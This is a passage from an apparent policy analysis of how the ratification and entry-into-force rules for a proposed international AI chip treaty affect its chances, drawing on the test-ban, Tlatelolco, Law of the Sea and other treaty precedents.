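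Among the chokepoint states, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea ratified the test ban, but Taiwan could not because it is outside the UN. In the United States, the Senate held up the test ban, and a president ended the original Trans-Pacific Partnership by withdrawing, which required no vote. The United States did ratify the two short-list treaties and the Chemical Weapons Convention, the last four days before the convention would have taken effect without it.

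## How much would a lower threshold or a waiver help?

In the running example, letting any four of the five chokepoint states bring the treaty into force would more than double its chances. If each state independently has an 80 percent chance of ratifying, all five ratify 33 percent of the time. Exactly four ratify another 41 percent of the time, so a four-of-five rule gives the treaty a 74 percent chance. A three-of-five rule gives it 94 percent.

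A lower threshold helps less when the states face the same risks. The next table compares the independent case with the common-shock model, in which each state has a 95 percent chance of ratifying in a favourable world and a 35 percent chance in an unfavourable one. The waiting times come from the exponential model with a 12-month mean.

| Entry-into-force rule | Chance if risks are independent | Chance with a common shock | Average wait |
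|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 33% | 58% | 27 months |
| Any four | 74% | 75% | 15 months |
| Any three | 94% | 81% | 9 months |
| The United States and any three others | 66% | 71% | 18 months |
| Two named states and any one other | 63% | 70% | 18 months |

Lowering the threshold from five states to four raises the chance of entry into force by 41 percentage points when risks are independent, but by only 16 points with a common shock. In the unfavourable world, a four-of-five rule succeeds about 5 percent of the time and a three-of-five rule 24 percent, because several states fail to ratify together. A lower threshold protects the treaty against a setback in one country, such as the fall of a Dutch cabinet, but much less against a chip slump that turns all five parliaments against it.

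Requiring particular states to ratify removes most of the gain from a lower threshold. Two named states have a 64 percent chance of both ratifying, so no rule that requires both can give the treaty a better chance of entering into force. Also requiring any one of the other three lowers that chance by less than a percentage point.

Under a four-of-five rule, negotiators also don't need to identify the weakest state. In the earlier group, whose chances of ratifying ranged from 50 to 90 percent, removing the weakest state from the list raised the treaty's chance from 23 to 45 percent. Requiring any four raises it to 66 percent, because the treaty can then enter into force even if one of the stronger states unexpectedly fails to ratify.

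### When refusing no longer stops the treaty

These figures assume that each state is as likely to ratify under one rule as under another, which is doubtful. A parliament that votes no blocks the treaty under an all-must-ratify rule, but under a four-of-five rule the treaty may enter into force without its country. Some parliaments would consider that worse than having no treaty, while others would prefer it to joining.

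The earlier payoff example shows how a four-of-five rule tempts a state to stay out. If the other four ratify, the fifth gets 8 by joining and 12 by staying out. If only three others ratify, it gets 5 by joining, which brings the treaty into force, and nothing by staying out.

Suppose a government has to choose before it knows what the other four will do. If it thinks each of them has an 80 percent chance of ratifying, there is a 41 percent chance that all four will ratify and the same chance that exactly three will. Joining is then worth 5.3 on average and staying out 4.9, so it should join. If it puts their chances at 90 percent, staying out is worth 7.9 and joining only 6.7. The two choices are worth the same at 83 percent. Governments would therefore be most tempted to free ride when they were confident that the other parliaments would ratify.

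In practice, governments can watch each other's votes. Once three states have ratified, each of the remaining two would prefer the other to go next, since the one that completes the treaty gets 5 and the one left outside gets 12. This is the same waiting game as before, with a smaller prize. Under the earlier assumptions, one of the two ratifies after about seven rounds on average, compared with more than 15 when every state must ratify.

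A holdout also has much less to bargain with. Under the strict rule, it could bargain over the 32 that the other four stood to lose. Once a four-member treaty is in force, the fifth state's membership is worth 3 to each of the others, or 12 in total. But the fifth state now loses 4 by joining, so the others have to pay it at least 4. Under the strict rule, it gained 8 by ratifying and needed no payment.

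Members can change this calculation by penalising states that stay out. In the payoff example, any penalty above 4 makes joining the better choice. A penalty can even get a parliament that dislikes the treaty to ratify it. On the strictness scale, a South Korean assembly with an ideal point of 1 accepted nothing stricter than today's level of 2. Suppose the other four states went ahead, and their trade rules for outsiders hurt Korean chipmakers as much as domestic controls of strictness 5 would. The assembly would then prefer any treaty up to 5 to staying outside, even though its views had not changed. The difficulty, as with sanctions in general, is that members would be penalising a country whose memory chips they need.

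Koplow accepts a similar trade-off for the test-ban treaty. If the treaty could take effect without the holdouts, campaigners could no longer tell each of them that it was blocking the treaty for everyone else. Koplow answers that this argument had failed for two decades, and that bypassing the holdouts would also reduce the concessions they could demand for joining.

### What a smaller treaty is worth

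A lower threshold makes a treaty more likely but may leave it with fewer members, so the treaty's value matters as well as its chances. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the full treaty is worth 100 and a four-member treaty is worth 60. In the payoff example, a four-member treaty produces 80 percent of the full gain, but that leaves out leakage to the state outside the treaty.

Under the all-must-ratify rule, the treaty is then worth 33 on average, because it has a 33 percent chance of being worth 100. The four-of-five rule adds a 41 percent chance of a treaty worth 60, which raises the average to 57. The next table shows how that figure changes if the lower threshold makes states more or less willing to ratify.

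| Each state's chance under the four-of-five rule | Chance of entry into force | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 84% | 68 |
| 80% | 74% | 57 |
| 75% | 63% | 47 |
| 70% | 53% | 38 |
| 67% | 46% | 33 |
| 60% | 34% | 23 |

The lower threshold loses its advantage when each state's chance of ratifying drops from 80 percent to about two-thirds. The treaty is still more likely to enter into force than under the strict rule, at 46 percent against 33, but it so often lacks a member that its average value is the same. A government that counted only the chance of entry into force would prefer the lower threshold until each state's chance fell to about 60 percent.

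When the states share their risks, less free riding is enough to cancel the benefit of a lower threshold. In the common-shock model, the chance of entry into force is 58 percent under the strict rule and 68 percent under the four-of-five rule, a gain of 10 points instead of 25. That gain would disappear if free riding cut each state's chance of ratifying in the favourable world from 95 to 89 percent, which lowers its overall chance only from 80 to about 75 percent.

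The strict rule is the right one if a single outsider makes the treaty worthless. A four-of-five rule then yields an average of 33 at best, and probably less, since the four members would be restraining their own firms while the fifth state's firms took their customers. If a four-member treaty were worth −20 to its members, the average would fall to 25.

However, the five chokepoint states probably do not all matter this much. On the earlier estimates, the United States is the hardest to do without and Japan is among the easiest. Suppose the treaty is worth nothing without the United States, 40 without Taiwan, 50 without the Netherlands, 75 without South Korea and 85 without Japan. A rule that requires the United States and any three others then has an expected value of 53, compared with 33 if all five must ratify. Also requiring the Netherlands and Taiwan, plus either South Korea or Japan,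 gives 46. On these numbers, drafters should require a particular state's ratification only if the others would rather have no treaty than one without it.

### Waivers that each state makes for itself

Drafters can also write a strict rule and let each state set it aside for itself. The best-known example is the Treaty of Tlatelolco of 1967, which bans nuclear weapons from Latin America and the Caribbean. Under Article 28, the treaty was to take full effect only after every state in the region had ratified it and outside powers had ratified two protocols, one for countries with territories in the region and one for countries with nuclear weapons. But the same article gave each signatory an "imprescriptible right to waive, wholly or in part" these conditions for itself, when it ratified or later. According to Koplow, the clause was a compromise between Brazil and Mexico over how strict the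 rule should be.

The treaty took effect one state at a time. It bound its first members by April 1968, 14 months after it opened for signature, and within eight years it was in force for about three-quarters of the eligible states. Four important countries were not yet bound. Argentina had signed but not ratified, Cuba had not signed, and Brazil and Chile had ratified without using the waiver. The treaty took effect for Argentina, Brazil and Chile in 1994. Cuba followed in 2002, which brought the treaty into full effect for all 33 states, 35 years after its signature.

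John Redick, a specialist on the treaty whom Koplow cites, argues that it was useful even without these countries, because it set a regional standard that made the absentees look out of step with their neighbours. That is plausible but hard to prove. Argentina and Brazil had both returned to civilian government in the 1980s, and in 1991 they agreed to inspect each other's nuclear facilities, which may have mattered more than any pressure from the treaty. While both had unsafeguarded enrichment programmes, the treaty did not restrain either of them.

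The waiver probably worked as well as it did because most states gave up little by waiving. A country with no nuclear programme gave up nothing it was using. Argentina and Brazil, which had the most to give up, were among the last to accept the treaty. Like them, every chokepoint state would have a lot to give up. In the payoff example, a state that waives the rule alone loses 4, and two states that waive it together lose 1 each. Members gain only when there are at least three of them, so no government would want to be the first to waive.

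A conditional waiver could solve this problem. The Tlatelolco clause allowed partial waivers, so an AI treaty could let the Netherlands declare that it would not wait for Japan or South Korea but would still wait for the United States and Taiwan. Each state would in effect write its own threshold rule. Koplow expects this sort of bargaining over the test ban, where the United States, for example, might insist on Russia and China being bound but not on North Korea. Koplow also notes that the arrangement can fail if one state waits for a second, the second for a third, and so on.

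### A conference that can relax the rule

The states that have ratified can decide together to waive the rule, instead of each waiving it for itself. Koplow describes a treaty that starts with demanding conditions for entry into force and lets a later conference bring it into force for some or all of the consenting states. A similar method determined how long the Non-Proliferation Treaty would last. After 25 years, a conference was to choose how long to extend it, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely.

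The test-ban treaty also provides for conferences, but they can't do this. They meet to speed up ratification, decide by consensus, and can't change the list of 44 states. Governments had held nine of these conferences by 2015.

A useful conference clause would have to specify who votes and how many votes are needed. If every signatory had a vote and the conference needed consensus, the holdout could stop the others from going ahead without it. Suppose only the ratifying states vote, four of the five have ratified, and each of the four is 90 percent likely to agree to go ahead without the fifth. If all four must agree, they do so 66 percent of the time, and the treaty's overall chance of entering into force is 60 percent. If three of the four are enough, the overall chance is 72 percent, close to the 74 percent of a four-of-five rule. An outvoted state would need the right to remain unbound,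 or its parliament might not ratify in the first place.

One advantage of the conference over a fixed threshold is that its members know, when they vote, who is missing and how far the supply chain has moved since the signature. They could go ahead without Japan but refuse to do so without the United States. However, if everyone expects the conference to relax the rule, a nervous parliament can no longer rely on the strict rule to ensure that all its competitors will be bound. A threshold that falls automatically on a fixed date, as in the original Trans-Pacific pact, has the same drawback.

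### Repairing a treaty after signature

If a treaty that has not entered into force lacks a waiver or conference clause, its supporters need a second treaty to change it, because its own amendment procedure is not in force either. The model is the repair of the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention, which had a different problem from the test ban. The convention needed any 60 ratifications and reached that number in 1993, so it was due to enter into force in November 1994 without the United States and most other industrial countries. These were the states most likely to mine the deep seabed, and they had stayed out because they objected to the convention's rules on mining it.

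Governments therefore negotiated an implementing agreement that rewrote the mining rules, and adopted it on 28 July 1994. They applied it provisionally from the day the convention entered into force and brought it fully into force in 1996. To avoid the earlier mistake, they set its threshold at 40 states, including at least seven that had already invested in seabed mining, five of them developed countries.

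The agreement also let states that had already ratified the convention sign the new text and become bound after 12 months without ratifying again, which spared governments a second round of domestic approval. Koplow reports that sixteen states did this and two others joined by signature alone. The repair succeeded with nearly every state except its main target, the United States, which remains outside. The US Senate has never approved either text.

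Governments have also tried changing a treaty's terms, with mixed results. A 1973 convention on pollution from ships needed 15 states with half the world's merchant tonnage. By 1976 only Jordan, Kenya and Tunisia had ratified it, with less than 1 percent of that tonnage. After a series of tanker accidents, governments absorbed it into a 1978 protocol that gave states several more years to deal with chemical pollution, and the combined treaty entered into force in 1983. The threshold stayed the same, but states had to accept less at the start. START II, a 1993 treaty between the United States and Russia on nuclear arsenals, took so long to ratify that the two governments had to extend its deadlines in a 1997 protocol. The US Senate had already approved the treaty but never voted on the protocol, and neither took effect.

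Koplow's proposal for the test ban borrows from both Tlatelolco and the Law of the Sea. A new implementing agreement would copy the whole test-ban treaty except for the rule about the 44 states. Each government would make two choices:

- It could consent to the new agreement by signature with immediate effect, by signature with a one-year delay, or by signature followed by ratification.
- It could accept the test ban at once, after a year, or only when all 44 listed states had ratified the original treaty.

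Governments could change their minds about either choice. The agreement would take effect a year after any 20 states had consented to it. A state could join only if it also ratified the original treaty, so each listed state that joined would still bring that treaty closer to entry into force.

Under the proposal, a state that ratified because it wanted every rival bound could stay with the original rule and would have no new duties. It would lose only its ability to keep the others waiting, which Koplow does not regard as a right that the law should protect. The result would be untidy, because the same organisation would have two classes of members paying different dues.

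The larger obstacles are political. Koplow expects the US Senate to insist on a second vote if it approves the original treaty before the new agreement exists. He also doubts that other governments would do the work without some confidence that the United States would join. Gabriella Venturini, a legal scholar whom Koplow cites, thought it highly unlikely that the test-ban states would attempt anything so complicated, and they have not done so in the nine years since Koplow published the idea.

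For a chip treaty, it would be safer to include the waiver from the start. A four-of-five rule in the original text would raise the treaty's chance of entering into force from 33 to 74 percent. Adding the waiver later would raise it to only 60 percent if that required new votes in four parliaments, each with a 90 percent chance of success. Four governments that already disagreed about the fifth might also find it hard to negotiate a second text.

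### What two AI texts do

The Council of Europe's AI convention has such a low threshold that it could enter into force without any of the five chokepoint states. It needs five ratifications, three of which must come from the Council's 46 members. Andorra, Iceland and San Marino could supply those three, and the Netherlands is the only chokepoint state that belongs to the Council.

A threshold like this is hard for any one state to block. If 15 states each have a 40 percent chance of ratifying, the chance that at least five do is 78 percent, ignoring the condition about members. If a treaty instead required five named states to ratify, each would need a 95 percent chance of doing so to give about the same odds. But a low threshold doesn't make ratification quick. The United States, Britain and the European Union were among the first to sign the convention in September 2024, and a year later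 it had more than a dozen signatures and no ratifications.

The low threshold suits the convention, which mainly concerns how each government protects people's rights from AI systems on its own territory. Iceland's citizens benefit from that protection whether or not Japan has joined. The same rule would be much riskier for a chip treaty, because the effectiveness of a cap on computing power depends on what other states do. The Law of the Sea shows that when any state's ratification counts, a treaty can reach the required number without the members it needs.

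The most detailed proposal for a strong AI treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California research group that believes superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at every mental task, would probably cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a limit some models had already exceeded in 2025, and would place large groups of AI chips under inspection.

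The draft begins with the United States and China, which would form an Executive Council that decides by consensus. Other countries would join over time, and Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to have enough influence to bring in nearly all of them.

The draft does not settle whose ratifications would bring it into force. None of the fifteen articles described in MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, covers entry into force, yet several of the draft's deadlines run from the date it takes effect. For example, members would have 120 days from then to move their large groups of chips into declared facilities, and a first review conference would follow after three years.

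This gap matters because the Vienna Convention's default rule would then apply, and it requires the consent of every negotiating state. A treaty negotiated by Washington and Beijing alone would need two ratifications, but if they invited the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea to help write the rules on chipmaking, each of those countries would gain an unintended veto. The drafters could avoid this with one sentence making entry into force depend only on ratification by the two founding states.

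Letting the treaty start with two states helps less if one of them must be the United States, because the US Senate vote is the hardest to win. If each state had an independent 80 percent chance of ratifying, the treaty's chance would rise from 33 percent with five states to 64 percent with two. But suppose the United States has a 40 percent chance and every other state has a 95 percent chance. The treaty's chance is then 33 percent if the United States and the four other chokepoint states must all ratify, and 38 percent if only the United States and China must.

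A treaty between two states would also have limited value until others joined. Scher and colleagues estimate that without worldwide enforcement, an American and Chinese halt would last only until the next-closest country caught up, probably in a couple of years. If the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea each took 12 months on average to ratify, the last would join after about 22 months. At the slower pace of past investment treaties, about 20 months per state, the last would join after about three years. Taiwan would need a separate arrangement, which Scher and colleagues would model on its existing nuclear inspections.

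The draft would put pressure on countries that stayed out. Members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and if other measures failed, members could use cyber or military action against a country that was trying to build superintelligence. Countries that joined later would also have less say, because the Executive Council could amend the treaty by consensus of its own members. A Dutch or South Korean parliament would therefore be accepting a text that the United States and China could rewrite without its consent. Scher and colleagues allow for adding states with "specific leverage over AI development" to the Council. A seat is an obvious demand for a chokepoint state to make in return for joining, and each new seat would add another veto over later changes.

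## Can the treaty start in part while ratifications are pending?

A lower threshold or a waiver lets the whole treaty start sooner. Drafters could instead keep the all-must-ratify rule for the duties that need it and let the others start earlier. Staggered obligations, which begin on different dates or as different sets of states ratify, would allow this with one text and one round of votes.

Under a simple schedule for the five chokepoint states, the treaty would enter into force after two ratifications, and those two states would start reporting their chip sales. Inspections of data centres and chip factories would begin once three states had ratified. Limits on production and exports would begin only after all five had ratified. The next table uses the earlier illustrative figures, in which each state takes 12 months on average to ratify and has an 80 percent chance of doing so by a given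 deadline.

| Duty | Ratifications needed | Average wait | Chance of starting by the deadline, independent risks | With a common shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting chip sales | 2 | 5 months | 99% | 89% |
| Inspections | 3 | 9 months | 94% | 81% |
| Limits on production and exports | 5 | 27 months | 33% | 58% |

The limits take effect no sooner than they would under a plain all-must-ratify rule, but reporting starts about 22 months before them. If the fifth state never ratifies, the others still have reporting and inspections. Their treaty is also in force, with a working amendment procedure that the test-ban states lack, so they could later relax the condition on the limits.

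### Which duties can safely begin early

A duty is worth starting once each member gains more from the group's compliance than its own compliance costs. In the payoff example, this happens when *k* members comply and *k* × *b*, the benefit each receives, is greater than the cost *c*. Suppose that each state's reporting costs it 0.5 and benefits every state by 0.3. Two members then gain 0.1 each. If each state's inspections cost it 2.5 and benefit every state by 1, two members lose 0.5 each, but three gain 0.5 each.

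The limits cost each member 7 and bring it 3 for every state taking part, so by this test three members would be enough. But the test leaves out the orders that members lose to firms outside the treaty. If each absent state cost every member another 6 in lost sales, four members would each get 12 − 7 − 6 = −1, and the limits should wait for the fifth state. If the loss were only 4, each would gain 1, and the limits could start with four members.

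Whether a government can undo a step also matters. A state can stop reporting sales at any time, but it cannot take back the figures it has already sent, and companies are protective of that data. When the US Commerce Department asked chipmakers for sales and inventory data in 2021, Samsung, SK hynix and TSMC replied but withheld details about their customers. A treaty could let companies report totals to a neutral office. Two states could already use such reports to trace smuggled chips without help from the other three.

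Inspections are harder to start early, because inspectors would learn details about a factory that its foreign rivals do not yet have to reveal about their own. Writing manuals, training inspectors and making practice visits to volunteer factories carry much less risk. Limits are riskiest for the states that adopt them first. If South Korea capped its sales of high-bandwidth memory before the United States did, buyers could sign long contracts with Micron, and South Korean firms might not win those orders back after the United States ratified. The Netherlands would risk less by restricting extreme-ultraviolet machines early, since no rival could take ASML's orders. Any duty to destroy chips should take effect last.

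An early start also changes the last ratifier's incentives. If reporting and inspections already gave every state, including the one still outside, 3 of the treaty's 8 points, the last state would gain 5 points from ratifying instead of 8. The others would lose 20 points instead of 32 if it refused, so it could demand less from them. But a parliament that rated the political damage of a yes vote at 6 points would now refuse, though it would have ratified under the plain rule.

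### Applying a treaty before it enters into force

Provisional application can begin with signatures alone, while staggered obligations still need a few ratifications. Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows states to apply all or part of a treaty before it enters into force, if the treaty provides for this or the negotiating states agree to it in some other way. Provisionally applied obligations are legally binding while they last. A state can stop applying the treaty provisionally by notifying the others that it does not intend to join, unless the states have agreed otherwise.

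Without such an agreement, only Article 18 applies, and it imposes a weaker duty not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose. For a state that has ratified, this duty lasts only while entry into force "is not unduly delayed", and the Convention does not define undue delay. Carlson thought in 2019 that 22 years of waiting had not by itself released the states that had ratified the test ban from this duty, since the halt to testing was holding and the monitoring network was operating.

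Article 18 of the Vienna Convention would do little to protect a chip treaty before it enters into force. A nuclear explosion would plainly defeat the purpose of a test ban, but ordinary chip sales probably wouldn't defeat the purpose of a treaty whose limits had not begun. A rush to sell stockpiled processors might. The article also wouldn't require anyone to report sales or admit inspectors. The United States has not ratified the convention, and Carlson notes a dispute over whether it accepts Article 18. A former senior official told a Senate committee in 2016 that senators had disliked duties that arise before they vote.

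The test-ban treaty shows how much can operate before entry into force. Its verification system has to be ready on the day the treaty takes effect, so the signatories had to build it in advance. In November 1996 they created a Preparatory Commission by resolution, with the standing of an international organisation and the power to conclude agreements. By March 2019, according to Carlson, the commission had certified 297 of the 337 planned stations and laboratories, and its budget for 2018 was $132 million. The network detected all six North Korean nuclear tests and tracked radioactive gases from the Fukushima reactors. It also provides data for tsunami warnings, so governments benefit from it even if the treaty never takes effect.

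The signatories held back on-site inspections and the full procedures for settling disputes. Cooperation on the rest has been uneven. Koplow reports that China, Egypt, India, Iran and Pakistan were among the countries slow to set up stations or unwilling to send data before entry into force. As of 2007, 42 states had never paid their dues.

A commission for a chip treaty could design the reporting forms, train inspectors and run trial visits. Taiwan could take part through its unofficial offices, because this would not require a depositary to accept a ratification from Taipei.

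Governments went further with the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which capped tanks, artillery and aircraft between the Atlantic and the Urals, by applying the limits themselves before it entered into force. Twenty-two states signed it in November 1990, and all of them had to ratify it. Then the Soviet Union broke up, and in mid-1992 some of its successor states had still not ratified. The governments agreed to apply the whole treaty provisionally for 120 days from 17 July 1992. The last ratifications arrived in time for it to enter into force on 9 November, and members had 40 months from the July date to destroy surplus weapons.

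The gap was short, and none of the states that had yet to ratify opposed the treaty. A 1999 revision also needed every member's ratification, but only four of the 30 signatories completed domestic approval, and it never took effect. NATO members were waiting for Russia to withdraw troops from Georgia and Moldova before ratifying. Provisional application is much less likely to work when states disagree in this way.

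Carlson's longest-lasting example is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) of 1947, which operated provisionally for 47 years. Eight governments, including the United States and the Netherlands, agreed to apply it from 1 January 1948 if all eight signed a short protocol by 15 November 1947. They all signed within weeks because only executives had to act. The protocol also required little change to national law, since countries could keep existing legislation that conflicted with many of the trade rules, and any of them could leave on 60 days' notice.

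### Canada's trade agreement with the European Union

The EU and Canada signed a trade agreement in October 2016 and have applied most of it provisionally since 21 September 2017. It can't enter fully into force until every EU member state ratifies it, and in 2025 only 17 of the 27 had. The Dutch lower house approved it in February 2020 by 72 votes to 69, and the Dutch Senate in July 2022 by 40 to 35. Cyprus's parliament voted against it in 2020, and the French Senate did so in 2024.

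Neither vote stopped the agreement. The EU's governments had declared that provisional application would end if a member's ratification failed permanently and its government formally notified the others. Neither Cyprus nor France has sent that notice. A parliament can therefore reject the agreement without effect if its government does not want to end an arrangement that the other members are using.

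The EU's choice of which parts to start early has probably slowed ratification too. The tariff cuts began in 2017, but the special courts for foreign investors, which many opponents object to most, did not. A doubtful parliament already has the lower tariffs, so voting yes would mainly add the part it dislikes.

### Objections to an early start

Legislators may resent a treaty that is already operating when it reaches them, and their courts may side with them. In October 2016 Germany's Constitutional Court allowed provisional application of the EU's trade agreement with Canada only for subjects within the EU's own powers, and only if Germany could end provisional application on its own.

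The Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors in energy, gives a stronger reason for concern. Russia signed it in 1994 and applied it provisionally but never ratified it. In 2014 arbitrators in The Hague nevertheless ordered Russia to pay former shareholders of the oil company Yukos about $50 billion. The treaty limited provisional application to what each state's own law permitted, and Russia argued that its law did not permit this kind of arbitration. A Dutch court accepted this argument in 2016, but an appeal court rejected it in 2020, and Russia lost its last appeal in the Netherlands in 2025.

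Drafters can reduce this problem by listing exactly which articles apply early and asking each government to state at signing which of them its existing law covers. Export-licensing laws probably give all five governments most of the power they need to collect sales reports. Inspecting private data centres would probably need new legislation in several of them, so inspections should wait until after ratification. A time limit, like the 120-day limit of 1992, also makes it clear to parliament that its vote still matters.

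Easy exit is a more general weakness, because other governments may hesitate to rely on one that can leave by sending a letter. But states can withdraw from ratified treaties too, and GATT lasted for decades even though members could leave on 60 days' notice. Drafters can also make leaving less attractive. When Russia ended its provisional application of the Energy Charter Treaty in 2009, it still owed protection for 20 years to investments made before then. A chip treaty could similarly require a departing state to keep other members' sales figures secret.

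An early start may also remove the reason to ratify. Koplow cites experts who feared that provisional application of the test ban would create "a screen behind which nonparties could hide" and delay full entry into force indefinitely. The United States already receives the monitoring network's data without having ratified, which some critics consider unsustainable. Carlson expects the opposite effect if many states also apply the ban itself provisionally, because each state that joined would increase the pressure on those outside and make it harder to leave. Governments have never agreed to do this, so Carlson's prediction is untested.

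The record so far slightly favours the sceptics. The monitoring network has grown for three decades, but no listed state has ratified since 2012. The holdouts' reasons have more to do with security rivalries and the US Senate than with the network, though, so they might have stayed out anyway. A chip treaty could guard against the problem by reserving benefits that reluctant states want for those that have ratified, such as access to other members' reports or a vote on the rules for inspections.

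### Framework conventions and conditional duties

Another way to start small is a framework convention, a treaty that sets general aims and institutions and leaves the demanding rules to later protocols. States ratify each protocol separately. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer contained no limits on chemicals, but governments agreed on limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol. The US Senate approved the 1992 climate convention within months, but in July 1997 it resolved by 95 votes to 0 that the United States should not sign a protocol that bound only richer countries. President Clinton never submitted the convention's Kyoto Protocol to the Senate for a vote.

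Holding two votes instead of one may make it easier or harder to get every state to accept the limits. Suppose each of the five states has a 90 percent chance of ratifying a mild framework and then an 85 percent chance of ratifying a protocol with limits. The chance that all five accept the limits is 26 percent, compared with 33 percent for a staggered treaty that each state has an 80 percent chance of ratifying in a single vote. But a parliament voting on the staggered treaty has to accept the limits at the outset, even if they start years later. If that lowered each state's chance of ratifying to 70 percent, the chance that all five ratify would fall to 17 percent. The two approaches are equally likely to succeed when each state's chance of ratifying the staggered treaty is about 76 percent.

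*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of proposals made since 2023, describes advice from the legal scholars Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos on keeping a framework from becoming too vague. They suggest naming the expected protocols at the start and setting timetables for negotiating them. This helps with delay, but a later Senate could still reject the protocols.

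Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional AI safety treaty. AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, would audit models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, governments would have to pause the model's development, which is the treaty's strictest duty. The treaty would also require security audits of AI companies and make cloud providers report how much computing power their customers use. Scholefield and colleagues think countries could adopt some of these measures at home before any treaty exists.

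The condition might make ratification easier, because legislators who disagree about the danger can support the same text. Suppose a pause would cause a country a loss of 10. A senator who sees a 5 percent chance that the institutes would ever require a pause would expect a loss of 0.5, while a more worried senator would value the protection. But a parliament would be handing a large decision to foreign officials without knowing which companies it would affect.

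The veto problem can also return when the institutes vote. Scholefield and colleagues do not specify how many must agree. Suppose there are five institutes, and each independently has an 80 percent chance of recognising a dangerous model and a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging a safe one dangerous.

| Institutes that must agree | Chance of pausing a dangerous model | Chance of pausing a safe one |
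|---|---|---|
| All five | 33% | Almost 0% |
| Any three | 94% | 0.1% |
| Any one | Almost 100% | 23% |

A majority does well on both counts in this example, but the institutes would use many of the same tests, so their mistakes would often coincide. Scholefield and colleagues also say the treaty would not be effective without both the United States and China, so the Senate's two-thirds rule would still apply.

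### Arrangements without ratification

The chokepoint states already coordinate without treaties. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, and in January 2023 it reached an unpublished understanding with Japan and the Netherlands. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 kinds of equipment that July, and the Netherlands began requiring them for some of ASML's deep-ultraviolet machines in September. Ministers issued both sets of rules under existing law, without needing parliamentary approval. The rules bind companies, but neither country has an obligation to the others to keep them.

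The Pax Silica declaration of December 2025 requires less. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*, reported that the Dutch attended the launch but signed only on 23 June 2026, the same day as the European Commission, because they wanted to move with their European partners. The other members did not have to wait. Sjoerdsma, the Dutch foreign trade minister, was in Washington mainly to argue against the MATCH Act. The cabinet hoped looking like a reliable partner would persuade Congress that existing Dutch controls were enough. The signature was therefore partly a bargaining move, and it left Dutch export policy unchanged.

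Ten Pax Silica members went further in November with the San Francisco Declaration, agreeing to treat the protection of AI supply chains as "a shared endeavour" (Deccan Chronicle, *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026). The signatories include the United States, Japan and South Korea, but not the Netherlands or Taiwan (Combs, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, 2026).

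The Financial Times expected the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the European Commission to sign the US-led declaration on AI supply chain security within days, according to 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Phoenix. But on 25 November, Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a commentary in a Chinese state newspaper, still counted only the United States and nine others as signatories, so the Dutch had probably not signed by then. They are willing to make general commitments on AI, though. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which they published on 10 November, describes the risks of the most advanced models as "inherently global".

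The San Francisco Declaration sets up five working groups but contains no common list of controlled technologies and no binding export limits, according to 凤凰网. But if its working group on supply-chain cooperation agreed on common definitions and forms for reporting chip sales, the first stage of a later, staggered treaty could begin soon after the first ratifications.

Arrangements like these avoid votes in five parliaments, but all five governments must keep choosing to maintain them. Suppose each has a 10 percent chance in any year of dropping its part, independently of the others. The chance that all five are still taking part after four years would be only 12 percent. If ratification cut the yearly risk to 2 percent, that chance would be 67 percent. These arrangements spread the risk over the years after the start, while an all-must-ratify rule concentrates it before the start.

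Ten percent a year looks too pessimistic for the Dutch and the Japanese. The Dutch controls have outlasted two changes of cabinet and became stricter in 2024, and Japan's have outlasted two changes of prime minister. US policy has been less steady. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule on chip sales to most of the world, and the Trump administration withdrew it that May, two days before companies had to comply. American pressure is also one reason the Dutch and Japanese rules exist, so a president who lost interest could weaken the controls in all three countries.
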